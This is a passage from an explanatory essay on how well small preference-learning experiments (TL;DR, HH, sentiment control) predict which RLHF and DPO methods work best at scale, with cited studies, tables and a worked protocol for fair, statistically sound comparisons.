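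Ivison and colleagues' comparison of datasets and algorithms supports Lambert's view. He also gives an example from OLMoE, a small open model from the Allen Institute. Its second version changed mainly the training after pretraining, and its average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. The base model alone therefore did not determine the result, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better data rather than other changes to the training.

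Lambert's view concerns DPO and similar methods, so it does not imply that offline and online training are interchangeable. On competitive programming, the gap between iterative DPO and PPO was large even though both could learn from test cases. Lambert also helped to build several of the models that made DPO popular, so his opinion is not fully independent of the adoption record.

### How much weight adoption deserves

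Adoption is informative only if developers would have been less likely to choose the method had it not been better. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{better}\mid\text{adopted})}{P(\text{not better}\mid\text{adopted})} = \frac{P(\text{adopted}\mid\text{better})}{P(\text{adopted}\mid\text{not better})}\times\frac{P(\text{better})}{P(\text{not better})}$$

Developers' use of reinforcement learning is stronger evidence of its quality than their use of DPO is of DPO's, because they have less reason to adopt a compute-heavy method unless it trains better models. DeepSeek, for example, used about 147,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1. Some invented probabilities illustrate the difference. Suppose DPO is initially as likely as not to train better models than PPO. Because DPO takes little compute, a developer might adopt it with a probability of 80% if it is better and 60%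 if it is not. Its adoption then raises the probability that it is better from 50% to only 57%. If a developer would adopt a compute-heavy method with a probability of 50% if it is better and 10% if it is not, its adoption raises the same 50% to 83%.

This argument weakens once a laboratory has built the software for reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, because adding a reward model then takes little extra work. Lambert expects this to move preference training back towards reinforcement learning. Such a shift would partly reflect convenience, as the move to DPO did.

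A method's absence from large models is even weaker evidence. Developers may have tried IPO or KTO at scale and found them worse, or may never have tried them, and outsiders can't tell which if no results were published.

Several teams made DPO work at 70 billion parameters and above, so its success was not just an artefact of small tests. Adoption cannot confirm that those tests ranked DPO correctly against other methods. Meta's unpublished large-scale comparison would be far better evidence of whether the ranking was right than any number of later models that reused the recipe.

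## How can a small test be made to predict better?

Running a cheap test and an expensive one on the same methods and comparing the rankings shows directly whether the first predicts the second. Few groups have done this for preference learning, because it means paying for the expensive runs that the cheap test was supposed to replace. Those that did found that the cheap test predicted fairly well when it differed only slightly from its target, such as in who supplied the labels or how long training ran. None of these studies checked whether a small model's ranking of methods holds for a much larger one. A small group can still design its experiments to detect when a ranking begins to change.

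### Simulated labellers in place of people

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether replacing human labellers with language models changed the ranking of training methods. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 instructions, then applied four preference methods twice, once with comparisons made by language models and once with comparisons made by crowdworkers. Language models judged the first set of policies and people judged the second, always against answers from Davinci003, an OpenAI model. The table gives the win rates.

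| System | Simulated labels and judge (%) | Human labels and judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best of 1,024 samples | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration (imitating the best samples) | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Further SFT on the preferred responses | 36.6 | 37.9 |

Dubois and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.98 across eleven systems. These include GPT-4 and the raw LLaMA model, which almost any judge would put at opposite ends of the ranking. The correlation is 0.94 for the six systems in the table, because the two SFT models swap places. The four methods that use preferences kept their order, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

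This is good evidence for a narrow claim, because only the source of the labels and verdicts changed, while the starting model, its size and the instructions stayed the same. DPO tied with PPO at 46.8% in the simulation, but Dubois and colleagues never trained DPO on human labels, so we don't know whether the simulator ranks those two correctly.

The simulator needed inconsistent labels to reproduce the results obtained with human labels. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with the crowdworkers' majority choice about as often as another crowdworker did. But when GPT-4 supplied all the labels this way, over-optimisation disappeared and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human result. Dubois and colleagues therefore used 13 simulated annotators with different models and prompts, and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. Over-optimisation then appeared, as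 it had with human labels.

The noisy labels made the test predict better, but they produced a worse model. Human judges preferred PPO's output in 43% of comparisons after training on the noisy labels, and in 50% after training on GPT-4's consistent ones. The sentiment testbed's classifier is also perfectly consistent, so flipping some of its labels would be an easy way to try to improve that test.

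### Predicting which reward model trains the best policy

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, asked which quick measurements of a reward model predict the quality of the policy it trains. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models scored the responses, producing nine sets of preference pairs, and the team used DPO to train one copy of the Llama model on each set. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the nine trained policies and three unmodified Llama models.

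The team compared 12 metrics with the policies' final scores. The best predictor was simple accuracy, the share of human-labelled pairs in which the reward model scored the person's preferred response higher. Its Pearson correlation with the final scores was 0.77. A metric of how well a reward model reproduced people's ranking of 20 language models had almost no relationship with those scores. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a shorter account of the work, suggests that such a metric may suit choosing a judge, while accuracy suits choosing a training signal. RewardBench, the established test of reward models, correlated negatively with the final scores.

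Nine policies are too few to estimate the relationship precisely. A correlation of 0.77 from nine points has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the team chose the best of its metrics after seeing the results. The policy trained with the largest reward model (340 billion parameters) scored lowest, but four of the nine policies scored within 4 points of one another, and each score had a margin of error of about 10 points.

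The experiment can validate tests of reward models but not tests of algorithms, because every policy was trained with DPO. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may need different things from a reward model. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found some evidence for this. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and treated each in turn as the true reward. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, and policies whose reward models were about equally accurate could differ a lot in quality. Testing reward models on more responses per prompt improved the prediction, even with the same labelling budget.

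### Extrapolating from a short training run

Researchers can also use the early part of a run to predict the rest of it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did this for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They fitted the share of problems solved, $R$, to the compute spent so far, $C$:

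$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting score and $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches. The run makes half of its total gain by $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply the score rises. Two methods can therefore differ in how fast they learn, in the ceiling they approach, or in both.

For the main check, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model. The curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645. They continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the scores on 1,000 held-out problems stayed close to the prediction. The choice of curve mattered a great deal, because a power law fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

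Some settings that led early in training finished with lower scores. With batches of 768 responses, the fitted ceiling was 0.610 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ was about 2,500 GPU-hours. With batches of 2,048, the ceiling was 0.645 but $C_{\text{mid}}$ was about 10,900. According to these curves, after 4,000 GPU-hours the small-batch run had made 70% of its eventual gain and the large-batch run only 15%, so anyone comparing scores then would have chosen the small batch. Allowing the model to write longer answers also slowed early progress and raised the ceiling. Based on three repeated runs, the error in a ceiling is about 0.02, so the gap of 0.035 between the two batch sizes is probably real.

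How much one component helped also depended on the others. Calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early recipe, but made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model in the finished recipe. Testing a change in a weak recipe can therefore greatly overstate how much it will add to a strong one.

Most of these extrapolations covered only a doubling of compute, and the longest went from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that in mathematics, predictions were highly reliable up to twice the compute, but they were more variable on coding and planning. It also reports that the plateau usually appears too late for groups with little compute to observe, which makes $A$ hard to estimate from a small run.

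Each curve also describes one model on one set of training data. Khatri and colleagues fitted a separate curve to a larger model and left it to future work to find laws that connect model sizes. Their rewards came from checking answers. Training on a learned reward risks over-optimisation, where quality peaks and then declines, and this curve cannot show a decline because it never falls. On TL;DR or HH, a researcher would have to check whether quality peaks before trusting the fit.

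### Seventeen algorithms with equal tuning

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) ranks 17 algorithms on TL;DR and HH to help developers choose one. It gave each algorithm the same tuning budget, trying three values for each of three settings, or 27 combinations. The comparison took more than 3,500 runs, all with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The table shows how often PPO and the seven methods that did best on TL;DR beat the SFT model on 200 prompts, as judged by a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

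| Method | TL;DR (%) | HH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |
| DPO (online version) | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Imitating the best of N samples | 68 | 58 |
| GPO (a family that includes DPO and IPO) | 64 | 49 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |

Across all the methods, Spangher and colleagues' win rates on the two testbeds have a Spearman correlation of 0.71 under this judge and 0.65 under a smaller one, though they did not calculate these correlations themselves. Much of that agreement comes from methods that did badly on both testbeds. Among the seven best methods on TL;DR, the correlation falls to 0.55 under the larger judge and 0.14 under the smaller. Either testbed can therefore help to rule out poor methods, but is not much use for ranking the good ones.

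On TL;DR, IPO tied with REINFORCE with a baseline, but on HH it trailed by 18 points, more than three standard errors. Spangher and colleagues list IPO among the consistently best methods, which fits only the TL;DR result. Their judge was right only about 70% of the time, so differences of a few points mean little.

The methods had equal budgets but may not have been tuned equally well. The PPO sweep covered the learning rate, KL penalty and sampling temperature, but not batch size or advantage normalisation, which were among the changes that made PPO work well on code in Xu and colleagues' experiments. The best learning rate was also usually the lowest one tested, so some methods might have done better with a lower one.

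### A protocol for comparing two methods

In a fair comparison, each method should get the same number of trial runs, since otherwise the better-tuned method tends to win. Those runs should be spent on the settings that matter most to each method, and the search should widen whenever the best value lies at the edge of the range. DPO's $\beta$ and learning rate need tuning together. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that $\beta$ multiplies the gradient, so with plain gradient descent, halving $\beta$ halves the first update. In his experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, the policy drifted furthest at an intermediate $\beta$ and barely moved at the smallest one, where the most drift would be expected on the usual account of $\beta$. Common adaptive optimisers hide part of this effect.

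Researchers should choose settings on one set of prompts and report results on another. If 27 settings are equally good and each score has an independent error of 3.5 points, the highest score will overstate the method's performance by about 7 points.

The final comparison needs several training runs per method, preferably five or more, because luck in a single run can change the result by more than the difference between methods. It is also worth checking that the seeds work, as Li's faulty runs show. The check is quick, since two different seeds should give different losses within a few steps.

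Studying a trend requires at least three model sizes from one family, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly. Researchers can use results from the two smaller models to predict the result for the largest, and write the prediction down before running the largest model. They should retune at least the learning rate at each size, so that unsuitable settings do not change the ranking.

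On at least one task, scores should have room to rise or fall. Researchers can run a short pilot to find a baseline that both methods beat 30 to 70% of the time, because the test keeps at least 90% of its maximum sensitivity in that range. On TL;DR, this now means using a stronger model's summaries as the baseline instead of the Reddit posters' own.

Two judges should score the responses. Neither should be trained on the preference data used to learn the training reward, because a judge trained on that data may share the reward's mistakes. Both judges' scores need a correction for length, such as comparing only responses of similar length. If the judges disagree about which method is better, the experiment is inconclusive. A few hundred human judgements of the same responses would show whether both judges are wrong in the same way.

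Anyone claiming a safety benefit also needs a behavioural test from outside the training distribution. It should pair harmful requests with harmless ones that sound similar, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything. If people will use the model as an agent, the test should record what it does with tools as well as what it writes.

### When a change of order is real

Suppose three groups compare methods A and B at 1, 3 and 9 billion parameters. The invented figures below are A's win rate minus B's, each averaged over five seeds.

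| | 1 billion | 3 billion | 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 58 − 52 = +6 | 60 − 59 = +1 | 61 − 66 = −5 |
| Study 2 | 55 − 53 = +2 | 59 − 59 = 0 | 62 − 64 = −2 |
| Study 3 | 64 − 56 = +8 | 66 − 61 = +5 | 67 − 66 = +1 |

If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, this variation contributes $\sqrt{(2^2+2^2)/5} \approx 1.3$ points to the uncertainty of each lead. Let the choice of prompts contribute another 1.0. The standard error of a lead is then

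$$\sqrt{1.3^2 + 1.0^2} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

In Study 1, A leads by 3.8 standard errors at the smallest size and B leads by 3.1 at the largest, so the ranking of the two methods probably reverses between those sizes.

In Study 2 the order changes in the same way, but each lead is only about 1.3 standard errors. Two equally good methods would swap places between the smallest and largest models half the time by chance. If the true leads were 2 points, the group would need about eleven seeds per method and four times as many prompts to bring each lead to two standard errors. More seeds alone would not be enough, because the error from the prompts would remain.

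Study 3 is evidence that the lead shrinks as models grow, but not that it reverses. The lead fell by 7 points, and the standard error of that change is $\sqrt{1.6^2+1.6^2} \approx 2.3$, so the fall is probably real. A straight line through the three leads reaches zero at about 13 billion parameters, but the lead could just as well level off. Even predicting the 9-billion result from the two smaller sizes has a standard error of 3.6 points, more than twice the 1.6 points from measuring it directly.

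These thresholds suit a single comparison planned in advance. Ten methods make 45 pairs, and a few of those will appear to cross by chance unless the group sets stricter thresholds.

### What the small tests are still good for

Sentiment control is the best of the three for checking an optimiser, because the researcher knows the true reward. Each run also takes so little compute that the researcher can repeat it dozens of times to measure how much a method's results vary between seeds.

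TL;DR is useful for debugging a whole pipeline because missing end tokens or spaces and excessive length are easy to spot in a 40-token text. It also exposes badly chosen settings, and it is convenient for studying over-optimisation when a gold reward model is used in place of people.

HH is less useful for debugging, because a PPO implementation that failed on code performed almost normally on HH. Its flaws make it a good dataset for studying noisy labels, excessive refusals and what models learn from poor demonstrations. Its prompts are still useful when paired with newly written responses.

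All three tests can screen out methods before a larger experiment, but they may reject a method that does better at a larger size, as SimPO did on mathematics. It is safer to drop a method only if it fails at two model sizes after proper tuning.

### Can small groups afford this?

Such a protocol would be affordable outside large companies, at least for comparing two offline methods. Nine tuning runs and five final runs for each method at each of three sizes make 84 runs. Li's roughly 240 short runs cost about $705, or $3 each. If each of the 84 runs took ten times as much compute, the total would be about $2,500. Human evaluation would add to this. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 to evaluate one model.

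The objection is much stronger for online methods, for comparisons of many methods and for large models. Comparing twenty methods under the same plan would take 840 runs. At $3 per GPU-hour, Khatri and colleagues' experiments would have cost at least $1.2 million. If journals and conferences required evidence on that scale, the companies that publish the least about their training would end up doing the comparisons.

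A better rule is to ask for evidence in proportion to the claim. A group that claims only that one method beat another on TL;DR at one billion parameters needs fair tuning, several seeds and a sound judge, but not three model sizes. If it also releases its settings, trained models and individual responses, another group can add a larger size without repeating the original experiment. Researchers could also rescore the old responses when a better judge appears, which takes far less compute than retraining the models.

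Even by sharing work in this way, researchers still can't compare methods on the largest models. Companies that train these models sometimes make such comparisons, as Meta did with DPO and PPO for Llama 3, and they could publish the scores without further training.
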